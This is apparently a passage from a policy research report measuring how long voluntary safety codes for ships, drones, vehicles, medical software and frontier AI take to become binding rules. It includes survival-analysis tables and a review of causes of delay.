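Technical standards still fill in the details. Al-Faruque (2023) reported in *FDA recognizes three new international medical device software security standards* that the FDA had accepted standards on security throughout a product's life, data logging and software testing. Each may follow the same course as IEC 62304 and serve as a voluntary way to meet a binding requirement.

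### When the software is the device

A phone app that checks a photograph of a mole for signs of cancer is a medical device with no hardware of its own, which regulators call "software as a medical device." Such software fitted badly into rules written for equipment. Mintz points out that the usual American route to market requires a company to show its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and the closest comparison for early stand-alone programs was often a machine.

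The IMDRF published a common definition of software as a medical device on 9 December 2013 and a method for sorting such software by risk in September 2014. The method is based on how serious the patient's condition is, from non-serious to critical, and how much the software's output matters, from informing a doctor to guiding the next clinical step to treating or diagnosing. Software that diagnoses a stroke falls in the highest of four categories, while software that only adds background information for the same patient falls two categories lower.

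The EU made a version of this binding in Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, adopted on 5 April 2017. The rule puts software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, the second lowest of four classes. The software goes into class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A company can declare for itself that ordinary class I software complies, but software in any higher class needs a notified body. Under the old directives, much stand-alone software had been in class I.

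Rule 11 kept the IMDRF's criterion of severity but mostly left out its criterion of how much the software's output matters. Read literally, the rule would put a program that only informs a doctor about a dying patient in the same class as one that makes the diagnosis. EU guidance of October 2019 restored the second criterion by mapping the IMDRF's categories onto the European classes. Manufacturers depend on this guidance to interpret Rule 11, although it is not binding.

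The Regulation applied from 26 May 2021, after a one-year postponement because of the pandemic. That was 7.5 years after the IMDRF's definition and 6.7 years after its risk method. Class I software already on sale can stay in that class under the old rules until the end of 2028 if its maker met certain deadlines and does not change it significantly. For that software, the lag from the IMDRF's definition will be 15.1 years.

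The FDA adopted the IMDRF's paper on clinical evaluation as guidance in 2017 but kept its existing device classes, and the United States never wrote the forum's categories into a regulation. In December 2016, Congress had narrowed the legal definition of a device to exclude some health software, including certain programs whose reasoning a doctor can check independently.

### Software that changes after approval

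Device law is designed for products that stay much the same after approval. Manufacturers must assess each change and make a new submission for significant ones. Mintz explains that this works for hardware, which companies redesign at long intervals, but is a heavy burden for software that they can improve in days. Machine learning adds to the burden, because a company may want to retrain its program each time it collects more patient data.

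On 2 April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper proposing the predetermined change control plan. The company states in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The plan for a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans might allow retraining on images from new makes of scanner, provided that each new version detects at least as many bleeds as the old one on a fixed set of test scans. A version that passes can go to hospitals without another application, but any change outside the plan, such as looking for tumours, still needs one.

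Congress wrote these plans into law on 29 December 2022, in the same spending act as the cybersecurity duties, and made them available for every kind of device. The FDA had already accepted a plan in 2020, for software that guides heart ultrasound, but the statute removed doubt about the agency's power to do so. The FDA finished detailed guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan should describe the planned changes, set out the method for developing and testing them, and assess their risks.

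The section on change plans, which became law 3.7 years after the discussion paper, relieved companies of an existing duty to return for approval. The cybersecurity section, by contrast, imposed duties on companies that had been free to disregard the FDA's advice. Companies that do not want a change plan can carry on as before, but a company that obtains one must keep to it, much as a drone operator has to follow the conditions of a waiver. A forecast of when voluntary safety promises become compulsory should therefore leave out the 3.7 years, even though they look like the fastest conversion of advice into law in the American medical record.

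The adoption of ISO 13485 falls between these two kinds of law. The FDA made the standard compulsory, but the standard replaced requirements that were similarly demanding and lowered the cost of compliance. Industry support for the rule is therefore weak evidence of how companies would respond to a new obligation.

Advice on building machine-learning devices safely has not become binding. Regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain published ten principles in October 2021, and the IMDRF issued its own version in January 2025. The principles include training on data that represent the intended patients, keeping test data separate from training data, and monitoring the software in use. The FDA can use its general powers to ask about each of these when it reviews a device, which reduces the need for a dedicated rule.

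Some of the changes in 2026 loosened requirements. In January the FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software and will not enforce device rules against some programs that give a doctor a single recommendation. Its 2022 guidance had treated such programs as devices. The agency can reverse this change in enforcement policy without Congress or a new regulation.

In Europe, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), sent to the Council in December, would simplify the Medical Device Regulation and reduce its burden. Al-Faruque (2026), in *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*, reports that the proposal would clarify how software is classified and could delay the EU AI Act for devices. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, it would also tighten security by requiring manufacturers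 to design devices to minimise risks to data and availability, including those from software updates. Parliament and the Council have to agree on a text before these changes become law.

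## What do the cases show when they are put on one clock?

Half of the codes had become binding about eight and a half years after their first voluntary text appeared. This estimate includes codes that are still voluntary. Leaving those out gives a median of seven and a half years, which is too short.

### The combined table

The table lists seventeen cases, four or five from each field. "So far" marks an unfinished case, counted to 5 December 2026. EU rules count as national because they bind companies directly, like national law. Three labels refer to the routes described earlier. "Treaty" means that a treaty body converted its own code, "Own rule" means that a lawmaker or regulator wrote the text itself, and "Standard" means that a standard was accepted as a means of compliance.

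| Case | Start | Adopted | Applied | Lag in years | Route | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship safety management (ISM Code) | 19 Oct 1989 | 24 May 1994 | 1 Jul 1998 | 8.7 | Treaty | International |
| Ships in polar waters | 23 Dec 2002 | 21 Nov 2014 | 1 Jan 2017 | 14.0 | Treaty | International |
| Ships using low-flashpoint fuels | 1 Jun 2009 | 11 Jun 2015 | 1 Jan 2017 | 7.6 | Treaty | International |
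| Autonomous ships (MASS Code) | 8 Jul 2016 | By 1 Jul 2030 (planned) | 1 Jan 2032 (planned) | 10.4 so far | Treaty | International |
| UK: remotely operated workboats | 8 Jul 2016 | 20 Nov 2023 | 13 Dec 2023 | 7.4 | Own rule | National |
| US: drone Remote ID | About 1 Jan 2020 | 15 Jan 2021 | 16 Sep 2022 | 2.7 | Standard | National |
| US: drones beyond sight (Part 108) | 2017 | 7 Dec 2026 (deadline) | Not set | 9.4 so far | Standard | National |
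| EU: medium-risk drone flights | Jun 2017 | 24 May 2019 | 31 Dec 2020 | 3.5 | Standard | National |
| ICAO: remote pilots' licences | 2011 | 2018 | 3 Nov 2022 | 11.3 | Treaty | International |
| UN: automated lane keeping | 16 Jan 2014 | Jun 2020 | 22 Jan 2021 | 7.0 | Own rule | International |
| Germany: driverless vehicles | 16 Jan 2014 | 12 Jul 2021 | 28 Jul 2021 | 7.5 | Own rule | National |
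| UK: self-driving vehicles | 16 Jan 2014 | 20 May 2024 | Second half of 2027 (planned) | 12.9 so far | Own rule | National |
| US: automatic emergency braking | 17 Mar 2016 | 9 May 2024 | 1 Sep 2029 (planned) | 10.7 so far | Own rule | National |
| US: validating device software | Apr 1991 | 7 Oct 1996 | 1 Jun 1997 | 6.1 | Own rule | National |
| EU: classes for stand-alone medical software | 9 Dec 2013 | 5 Apr 2017 | 26 May 2021 | 7.5 | Own rule | National |
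| US: medical device cybersecurity | 2 Oct 2014 | 29 Dec 2022 | 29 Mar 2023 | 8.5 | Own rule | National |
| US and EU: IEC 62304 on device software | 9 May 2006 | None | None | 20.6 so far | Standard | National |

The clock for each case starts with the first voluntary text, whoever published it. For British self-driving vehicles that is J3016, which came before the government's testing code. For autonomous ships it is Lloyd's Register's guidance, which Maritime London's *LR defines 'autonomy levels' for ship design and operation* (2016) announced on 8 July 2016.

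The British workboat rule shows that a country can bind small crewless vessels long before IMO binds large ones. Maritime UK published the industry's voluntary code, *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships up to 24 metres in length*, in 2017. The government then revised its own code for commercial boats of up to 24 metres. According to the UK Ship Register (2023), the new edition followed about two years of talks with the industry and was the first to include remotely operated unmanned vessels. Regulations passed in 2023 give this code legal effect, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. They came into force eight years before the planned date for the compulsory MASS Code.

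| Group | Finished | Unfinished | Median of finished lags | Range of finished lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 12 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.7 to 14.0 |
| National | 7 | 4 | 7.4 | 2.7 to 8.5 |
| International | 5 | 1 | 8.7 | 7.0 to 14.0 |
| Treaty route | 4 | 1 | 10.0 | 7.6 to 14.0 |
| Own-rule route | 6 | 2 | 7.4 | 6.1 to 8.5 |
| Standard route | 2 | 2 | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |

International rules took about a year longer than national ones at the median, and their slowest cases took much longer. But four of the eleven national codes are unfinished, against one of the six international ones, so the gap is smaller than it looks. The standard route produced the two fastest conversions, though a median of two cases means little. It also produced the longest wait, for IEC 62304, which regulators have accepted for years without requiring it.

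Among the twelve finished cases, the median time from first text to adoption was 6.2 years, and the median time from adoption to application was 1.6 years. The second period ranged from 16 days for Germany's act on driverless vehicles to more than four years for the ISM Code and the EU's medical software classes. The adoption date alone is therefore a poor predictor of when companies will have to comply.

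### Counting the unfinished cases

Leaving out the unfinished cases can make the lag look much shorter than it is. Eleven of the seventeen codes in the table date from December 2013 or later, so none of those can yet have a lag of more than thirteen years. Seven of the eleven are finished, and the slowest took 8.5 years. The other four are still unfinished after 9.4 to 12.9 years.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958 and which medical researchers use to study patients' survival, corrects for this. It estimates S(t), the share of codes still voluntary t years after the start:

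S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over every time, up to t, at which a case finished

Here d is the number of cases that finished at that time, and n is the number still voluntary and under observation just before it. An unfinished case counts in n up to its present age and then drops out. It raises the estimate for the years it is known to have stayed voluntary, and no guess about when it will finish is needed.

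| Years since start | Still voluntary just before (n) | Became binding (d) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 17 | 1 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| 3.5 | 16 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.882 |
| 6.1 | 15 | 1 | 0.933 | 0.824 |
| 7.0 | 14 | 1 | 0.929 | 0.765 |
| 7.4 | 13 | 1 | 0.923 | 0.706 |
| 7.5 | 12 | 2 | 0.833 | 0.588 |
| 7.6 | 10 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.529 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 1 | 0.889 | 0.471 |
| 8.7 | 8 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.412 |
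| 11.3 | 4 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.309 |
| 14.0 | 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.154 |

All seventeen codes start as voluntary. Remote ID becomes binding at 2.7 years, so the share still voluntary falls to 16/17, or 0.941. Another code becomes binding at 3.5 years, and multiplying 0.941 by 15/16 gives 0.882. Until 8.7 years, this method gives the same result as simple counting, because every code that has not become binding is at least that old.

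The unfinished cases start to matter after 8.7 years, when seven codes are still voluntary. Part 108, the MASS Code and the US braking rule drop out of the count at 9.4, 10.4 and 10.7 years because their later outcomes are unknown. That leaves four codes when the ICAO licence rule becomes binding at 11.3 years, so the share still voluntary falls by a quarter, from 0.412 to 0.309.

The estimated median time from voluntary code to binding rule is 8.5 years, the point where the curve first drops below one half. An estimated 41% of codes are still voluntary after ten years, but counting only the twelve finished cases would lower that to 17%. The same method gives a median of 7.5 years for national rules. For international rules, the share still voluntary is exactly one half between 8.7 and 11.3 years, so the median could be anywhere in that range.

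The method assumes that a code which drops out of the count is as likely to become binding later as codes of the same age that stay in it. This is doubtful for IEC 62304, which may never become compulsory because regulators already get most of what they want from it. The right-hand end of the curve depends only on that standard and the Polar Code, so it is not very reliable.

Seventeen cases also leave a wide margin of error. A conventional 95% confidence interval for the median runs from 7.4 to 14 years. An estimated 59% of cases become binding within ten years, with an interval of about 35% to 82%. These intervals are too narrow because they assume that the cases are independent, but three of the driving cases start from the same SAE standard, and four of the ship cases depend on the IMO and its amendment procedure.

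The seventeen cases are also not a random sample of voluntary codes, because most are on the list only because a lawmaker took up the subject. Most of the AI standards that Schiff analysed remain voluntary. The curve can therefore help estimate how long conversion takes once lawmakers are interested, but it would greatly overstate the chance that a newly published standard becomes law.

The result could also depend on which cases were chosen. A wider count of thirty adds every other dated case from the four fields except the optional change plans for medical software. The additions include the code for dangerous goods at sea, the one-page American circular on model aircraft and the slow US adoption of ISO 13485. The median of the finished cases is then 7.6 years and the Kaplan–Meier median is 8.7, almost the same as before. The estimated share binding within ten years falls to 51%. The share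 binding within five years rises from 12% to 20% because the larger set includes more quick cases, such as ICAO's first rule on drones that cross borders.

### Starting from industry's text or the government's

Three of the seventeen lags are shorter if the clock starts at the first official guideline instead of the first industry text. The wait for binding rules on autonomous ships has lasted 7.5 years since IMO's trial guidelines, compared with 10.4 since Lloyd's Register's guidance. The British workboat rule took 4.5 years from the IMO guidelines instead of 7.4. Britain's self-driving law has been in progress for 11.4 years, counting from the government's testing code, instead of 12.9.

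The median is still 7.5 years for the finished cases and 8.5 years by the Kaplan–Meier estimate, because the other fourteen cases had only one kind of text to start from. But the choice of starting text can matter a good deal for a single forecast, as the three-year difference for autonomous ships shows.

Some lags could be longer if counted from earlier drafts or trade guides. The U.S. Naval Institute traces the Polar Code to an outside working group, led by Canada, that began in 1993 and produced a draft in 1998. Counting from that draft would make the lag 18.5 years. The Polar Code is already the slowest finished case in the table, so this would not change the median either.

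### How far timetables slipped

A lag includes the years before anyone decided to write a binding rule. Slippage measures only how much longer a task took than the people in charge planned. Two projects have published enough dates to calculate slippage.

The planned times below for autonomous ships come from the first road map, in IMO's *Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 105), 20-29 April 2022* (2022). Those for Part 108 come from the two deadlines in the 2024 Act, which total twenty months.

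| Step | Clock starts | Time planned (years) | Time taken or now planned (years) | Delay (years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary MASS Code adopted | April 2022 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Compulsory MASS Code in force | April 2022 | 5.7 | 9.7 (planned) | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Part 108 proposal published | May 2024 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Part 108 final rule published | May 2024 | 1.7 | 2.6 so far | 0.9 so far | 1.5 so far |

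The planned time for the voluntary MASS Code runs to the end of 2024, the latest date the timetable allowed. If the compulsory code slips again to 2036, its ratio will rise from 1.7 to 2.4. The ratio for the Part 108 proposal is high partly because four months was very little time to propose a rule on a disputed subject.

The presidential order of June 2025 gives another measure. It allowed 240 days for the final rule, but readers disagree about when that period began. Counting from the order puts the deadline at 1 February 2026, while the law firm DLA Piper (2025) counted from the proposal and arrived at 2 April. The FAA missed both dates and, by either count, has now taken at least twice the time allowed.

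These ratios come from projects that were conspicuously late, but the UN finished drafting its general rules on automated driving on schedule. Adding 50% to an official timetable is a fair first guess for a new kind of rule, but two projects are too few to tell how often it would be right.

### How long rulemaking takes elsewhere

Larger samples exist for rulemaking alone, the period from an agency's first formal step to its final rule. The most useful comes from GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), which covers all 58 significant standards that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. They took 93 months on average (seven years and nine months), with a range of 15 months to about 19 years. The average was 70 months in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s.

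Statutes or court orders set time limits for nine of the 58, and those nine averaged 55 months. The figures imply an average of about 100 months for the other 49. The deadlines do not explain the whole difference. For at least three of the nine, Congress had also exempted OSHA from certain procedural steps, such as taking public comments on a proposal. Congress may also set deadlines mainly for rules it already wants badly. Nine cases are too few to separate these explanations.

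GAO starts counting later than the combined table does, when OSHA first announced the work in the Federal Register or on its published agenda, so its figure leaves out any years in which employers had only voluntary advice. It stops counting when the final rule appeared, not when employers had to obey it. The closest equivalent among the seventeen cases is the 6.2 years from first text to adoption, and OSHA's average for rulemaking alone is longer. OSHA's rules face an unusually strict test in court and need evidence from one industry after another, as Moran (2012) told a Senate committee for GAO in *Workplace Safety and Health*.

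GAO's 93-month average also underestimates how long a standard takes, because it includes only the standards OSHA had finished. Officials told GAO that staff had been working on a silica standard since 1997 and a beryllium standard since 2000. Neither was final by April 2012, about 15 years after the silica work began.

OSHA also converted many voluntary codes very quickly, though only once. Its 1970 governing Act required the government to adopt existing national consensus standards within two years and let it skip the usual procedure. Hundreds of OSHA's current requirements refer to or draw on about 200 such standards. GAO found that the vast majority had not changed since then, despite decades of new equipment.

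The case histories allow a rough comparison of the last stage, from published proposal to final rule, in aviation, road safety and medical devices. OSHA took 39 months on average. The FAA took 16 months for Part 107 and a little over 12 for Remote ID, and it has spent 16 so far on Part 108. NHTSA took about 11 months for automatic emergency braking, and the FDA took 23 to adopt ISO 13485. These are a few rules on related subjects, so they don't show how fast the agencies normally work.

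The same dates also show that most of the time passed before regulators proposed a rule. Carmakers' voluntary braking pledge was more than seven years old when NHTSA proposed its rule, which it finished in less than a year. The first voluntary standard for flights beyond the pilot's sight was about eight years old when the FAA published its proposal. ISO 13485 had existed for more than 25 years before the FDA proposed to adopt it.

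## Why do some codes become binding quickly while others stall?

Most of the waiting happens before anyone proposes a rule, so delays mainly occur because officials do not start, or start and then hesitate. Six explanations recur in the histories of ships, drones, cars and medical software, and there are arguments for and against each. Seventeen cases are too few to separate the explanations statistically, because several usually apply at once. Pairs of similar cases with different outcomes are more informative.

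### Legal power and deadlines

A regulator that already has legal power can act without waiting for a legislature, as NHTSA did when it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. NHTSA has also long had the power to set safety standards for cars, but it has still set none for automated driving in general. Requiring crash reports was a much smaller task, for which the agency needed a list of companies, a form and a deadline. To regulate the driving itself, it would need objective tests for a machine that has to handle whatever happens on a street.

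Narrow duties came first in other fields too. ICAO's rule on authorising drones that cross borders began to apply fourteen years before the date ICAO set for standards on the aircraft themselves. The UN's rule for lane keeping should come six years before its general rule on automated driving.

Existing legal power can also leave a regulator with no reason to make a code binding. The FDA's general quality rule largely explains why the agency has never made IEC 62304 compulsory and took so long to adopt ISO 13485.

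Deadlines set by law have a mixed record. American workplace safety standards with a deadline took little more than half as long as those without one, but a deadline works best when it applies to companies directly. The duties in Congress's 2022 statute on medical device cybersecurity took effect on the date it set, 90 days after the president signed it. For drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, Congress instead gave the FAA a deadline to propose a rule, and the agency missed it by almost eleven months. A fixed calendar can also lengthen the wait, as the IMO's four-year cycle for SOLAS amendments did for autonomous ships.

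### Accidents and industry demand

Accidents persuade officials to start work, but they have not produced quick binding rules. The capsizing of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* led to IMO guidelines within 2.6 years, but the ISM Code did not become mandatory worldwide for any shipping company until 11.3 years after the accident. The Polar Code first applied 9.1 years after the *Explorer* sank. Medical device makers did not have to validate their software until about ten years after the last known Therac-25 overdose. An accident can bring faster action against one product when a regulator already has power over it, as the FDA did over the Therac-25.

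Two federal bills on automated driving failed despite the crash that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018. The bills would have loosened some limits on manufacturers as well as imposing duties on them, so the crash probably gave doubtful senators another reason to withhold support.

Companies sometimes want a binding rule because it would open a market, settle what the law requires, or replace differing local laws. That demand probably helped IMO's code for gas-fuelled ships and the EU's rules for medium-risk drone flights become binding quickly by the standards of their fields.

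American carmakers wanted a single national rule but did not get one, partly because the SELF DRIVE Act of 2017 would have overridden state rules. Industry demand seems to help when a rule replaces a ban or fills a gap, but much less when it takes power from another government.

### Disputed provisions and changes of government

One contested provision can delay a whole rule, as the argument over which aircraft must give way probably did with the FAA's rule on drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA finished its Remote ID rule little more than a year after proposing it, because it could drop the disputed internet requirement and keep the rest. It cannot drop right of way from the flight rule, which has to settle who yields when a drone and a helicopter meet.

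Much depends on whether drafters can remove the disputed part and still have a working rule. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee left high-speed craft out of the MASS Code and postponed binding standards for remote operators. NHTSA kept its disputed braking test but gave carmakers two more years than proposed to meet it. Cutting a provision may bring a rule into force sooner but leave the hardest hazard to a later one.

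A new government can most easily undo texts that never became law. Neither NHTSA's 2016 safety letter nor its proposed voluntary scheme of 2025 survived a change of president. Binding rules have lasted better. Britain changed government less than seven weeks after Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act, and the new ministers kept it. The FDA's adoption of ISO 13485 also took effect on schedule after a change of president. A new government can also speed up rulemaking. The FAA published its long-delayed drone proposal two months after President Trump ordered it to.

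### Do companies regulate themselves to keep the law away?

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) assumes that citizens who want a law must bear the cost of organising and lobbying for it. If companies restrain themselves first, a law would add less, and campaigning may no longer be worth the cost. Suppose a strict law is worth 10 to a group of citizens and campaigning costs them 4, for a net gain of 6. If companies volunteer restraint worth slightly more than 6, the citizens do better by not campaigning, and the companies avoid the stricter law.

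In this example nobody loses, since the citizens could still campaign and prefer not to. That result depends on whether they judge the voluntary scheme correctly. If they think it is worth 7 when it is worth 2, they give up a law they would have wanted.

Economists tested whether the threat of regulation leads companies to cut releases of toxic chemicals voluntarily, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat. Companies cut their releases where the threat grew. The same threat can prompt a voluntary code and later produce a law, so a short gap between the two is weak evidence that the code led to the law.

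Governments may also offer companies publicity and technical help in return for voluntary targets because political opposition has already ruled out a tax (Lyon, 2000, *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*). American climate policy produced many such agreements in the 1990s, when companies faced no serious threat of regulation. In these cases, the voluntary scheme exists because a binding law was not feasible, so abolishing the scheme would not make a law more likely.

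*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports survey experiments on how voters, activists and government officials responded when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes. Audubon, the American bird conservation society, helped reach the activists. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

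Survey answers are not the same as votes in a legislature, but the American braking pledge, a modest promise by almost the whole industry, closely fits the finding. The pledge delayed the law without preventing it, which helps explain why a narrow requirement well within NHTSA's powers is taking 13.5 years.

Dana and Nadler, in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found nearly the opposite in two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. When companies announced they were adopting a practice, public support for a law requiring it could rise, although the effect varied with people's political orientation. The two sets of results may be compatible, because Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring what companies had begun to do, while Malhotra and colleagues were interested in laws going well beyond that. A voluntary code may therefore make it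 easier to pass a law that copies it and harder to pass a stricter one.

### A step towards law, or a rival to it

Lawyers and political scientists who study treaties have tended to see voluntary texts more favourably. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes hard law as law that creates a legal obligation, is precise, and gives a third party, such as a court, authority to interpret and apply it. An agreement becomes softer as any of these features weakens. By this account, the UN's Regulation 185 on automated driving will be hard in obligation but soft in precision, because each approval authority must decide which risks are "unreasonable". The time a voluntary code takes to become a binding rule measures only the change in obligation.

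Soft law is easier to agree on, intrudes less on national sovereignty, and leaves room to learn when the facts are uncertain. It suited the MASS Code, which involved many governments and had few autonomous ships to learn from. Abbott and Snidal, quoted in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010), write that soft law is sometimes a "way station to harder legalization" but is often "preferable on its own terms". The ISM and MASS codes are of the first kind, since IMO's members planned from an early stage to make them compulsory. IEC 62304 is of the second, and nobody has planned to make it compulsory. A code seems to be a step toward binding law mainly when its drafters intend it to be.

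In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue that voluntary private standards are currently a better practical option for AI than traditional regulation, because experts can revise them faster and companies can use them across borders. They concede that nobody has to follow such standards and that industry may capture the committees that write them. Experience with medical devices only partly supports their argument, because IEC 62304, a standard for medical device software, owes much of its influence to binding duties.

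Shaffer and Pollack think earlier scholars missed a third possibility, in which governments use soft law to weaken hard law, or the reverse. A government that dislikes one agreement can promote another text, or another forum, to weaken it. They expect hard and soft law to build on each other when powerful states agree, and to undermine each other when powerful states disagree about who gains and who loses. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food.

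Such conflicts also lead negotiators to bargain harder over voluntary provisions that might later count against them, which makes soft law somewhat harder to agree on, while binding agreements become vaguer. A mild example of the harder bargaining occurred at IMO, where one delegation reserved its rights over its own waters while discussing the voluntary MASS Code. A national legislature can settle such a conflict by passing a statute, but IMO has no body above its member states that could do so.

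### How the Net-Zero Framework stalled

IMO's plan to cut greenhouse gas emissions from shipping, the Net-Zero Framework, had an established treaty, an approved text and a timetable, but governments have still not adopted it. Ships produce about 3% of global emissions, and in 2023 IMO's members set a target of net-zero emissions by or around 2050. The framework would turn that target into law. It would set a standard for emissions per unit of energy in a ship's fuel, tighten it over time, and charge for emissions above set limits. Part of the money would reward owners who used fuels with zero or near-zero emissions. According to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee, 83rd session (MEPC 83), 7-11 April 2025* (2025), the rules would cover ships over 5,000 gross tonnage, which emit 85% of the sector's carbon dioxide.

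The committee approved the Framework that April by 63 votes to 16. Green Award's *MEPC 83* (2025) called the formal vote unusual. Governments were to adopt it in October as an amendment to MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, and it would take effect in 2027 by tacit acceptance.

The adoption session opened on 14 October 2025. After repeated breaks and delays, Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning it for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, according to Bureau Veritas, a classification society. Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reported that supporters of the motion included the United States and some governments that had backed the Framework in April.

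Adjourning took only a simple majority, but adopting an amendment to MARPOL takes two thirds of the parties present and voting. In April, the Framework's supporters had 80% of the votes cast for or against. In October, the 49 governments that opposed adjournment were 46% of those voting. Some of the 57 that backed adjournment might have voted for the Framework if forced to choose, but defeating the motion would probably not have been enough to get the Framework adopted.

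Governments hardly changed their positions during the extra year. A working group met in London in the last week of November 2026 and produced no agreed text. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) reports that Japan and Singapore led informal talks and that some members objected to formally recognizing even a summary. Researchers at University College London found that most of the governments that spoke still supported the original design, while a minority, mainly oil producers, wanted a weaker one.

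According to The Maritime Executive's *Ahead of MEPC 85, Little Change in Position* (2026), members generally agreed on the technical core, which was how to calculate a fuel's emissions. They disagreed about money, especially about whether shipowners should pay into a central fund run by IMO. The United States proposed a voluntary reward scheme instead, the kind of soft alternative to a hard proposal that Shaffer and Pollack describe. Several delegations also argued that compulsory contributions fell outside the relevant annex of MARPOL, which turned a dispute over content into one over whether IMO had the legal power to act.

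Shipping companies wanted a global measure. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Members Slow Walks Decarbonization to Frustration of Shipowners* (2026) reports that 107 shipping organisations, fearing a spread of regional charges, called for a workable framework as the committee met on 30 November. Laura DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, had already said that the Framework "cannot be adopted, will never be enforced". Some large flag states joined the opposition. DiBella also threatened sanctions against ships and cargo from countries that supported the Framework, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026).

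The committee finished on 4 December without reconvening the adoption session. The result was a three-page outline. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) described it as a new, weaker text, but IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, told members that "it is not agreed text". Gao reports that Dominguez defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that a divided membership would have struggled to write guidelines and carry out the rules afterwards. He also said that changes of government and unexpected conflicts had affected IMO's work.

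Under the outline, the rules would take effect in 2029, two years late, and the first compliance period would start on 1 January 2030. The schedule is tight because members meet for one day, on 8 April 2027, and IMO must circulate a substantially changed text for at least six months before adoption. The adoption session could resume in the week after 14 October, so if governments do not settle the text in April, they will probably be unable to adopt it in October.

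Safety codes seldom move money between countries on this scale, so the MASS Code will probably face less opposition than the Framework did. But the Framework shows that an efficient amendment procedure can do little when a powerful government opposes the central provision and is willing to pressure other governments.

### The causes with the best support

Accidents, industry demand and changes of government all matter in particular cases, but none predicts the speed of conversion reliably. Four other causes have stronger support:

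- A narrow duty under an existing power becomes binding sooner than a general rule. The crash-reporting order and the UN's lane-keeping rule are the clearest examples.
- A disputed provision that drafters cannot remove causes long delays. It can stop a rule altogether if a powerful government opposes it.
- An application date written into the law itself is more dependable than a deadline for an agency to write a rule.
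- A modest promise by a whole industry can postpone a stricter law. The survey experiments support this, but the braking pledge is the only one of the seventeen cases that shows it plainly.

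## How far has frontier AI moved from promises to law?

Frontier AI developers made their first joint safety promises in July 2023. Lawmakers in the EU, South Korea and California have since turned some of those promises into duties, mostly to assess risks and publish safety plans. The US Congress has passed no law on the subject, and no treaty sets rules for the developers.

| Rule | Passed | First application | Years from 21 July 2023 |
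|---|---|---|---|
| US: reports to the government on the largest training runs | 30 October 2023 | January 2024 (revoked January 2025) | 0.5 |
| EU: duties for general-purpose models | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2.0 |
| EU: the Commission's power to enforce those duties | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 3.0 |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | 26 December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | 2.5 |
| California: SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 2.45 |
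| New York: RAISE Act | December 2025 | Set for 1 January 2027 | 3.45 if on time |
| US: federal statute on frontier safety | None | None | More than 3.4 |

### The promises

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to publish what each model could and could not do. They also promised to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. The commitments did not specify how bad a test result had to be before a company would withhold a model.

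On 30 October 2023 the G7 governments published a code of conduct with eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, including publishing their risk management policies. Since 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, has collected companies' written accounts of how they follow the code, but it does not audit them.

Anthropic published the first company safety framework on 19 September 2023. It set capability thresholds in advance and tied safeguards to them. For example, if a model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stronger security before going further. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their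 own thresholds. By March 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had counted twelve companies with published frameworks.

The lag is measured from the White House commitments because they were the first code aimed at the most capable models. For AI in general, the starting point would be earlier, perhaps the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in April 2019, and the EU's lag would be 6.3 years instead of 2.0. Those guidelines mainly concern discrimination, privacy and human oversight in particular applications, so they address a different hazard.

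### The EU wrote the statute first

The EU's lag of 2.0 years does not show promises turning into law at record speed, because the EU had started drafting its rules before the promises were made. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate risky uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for the general models that such applications are built on, and voted for them on 14 June 2023, five weeks before the White House commitments.

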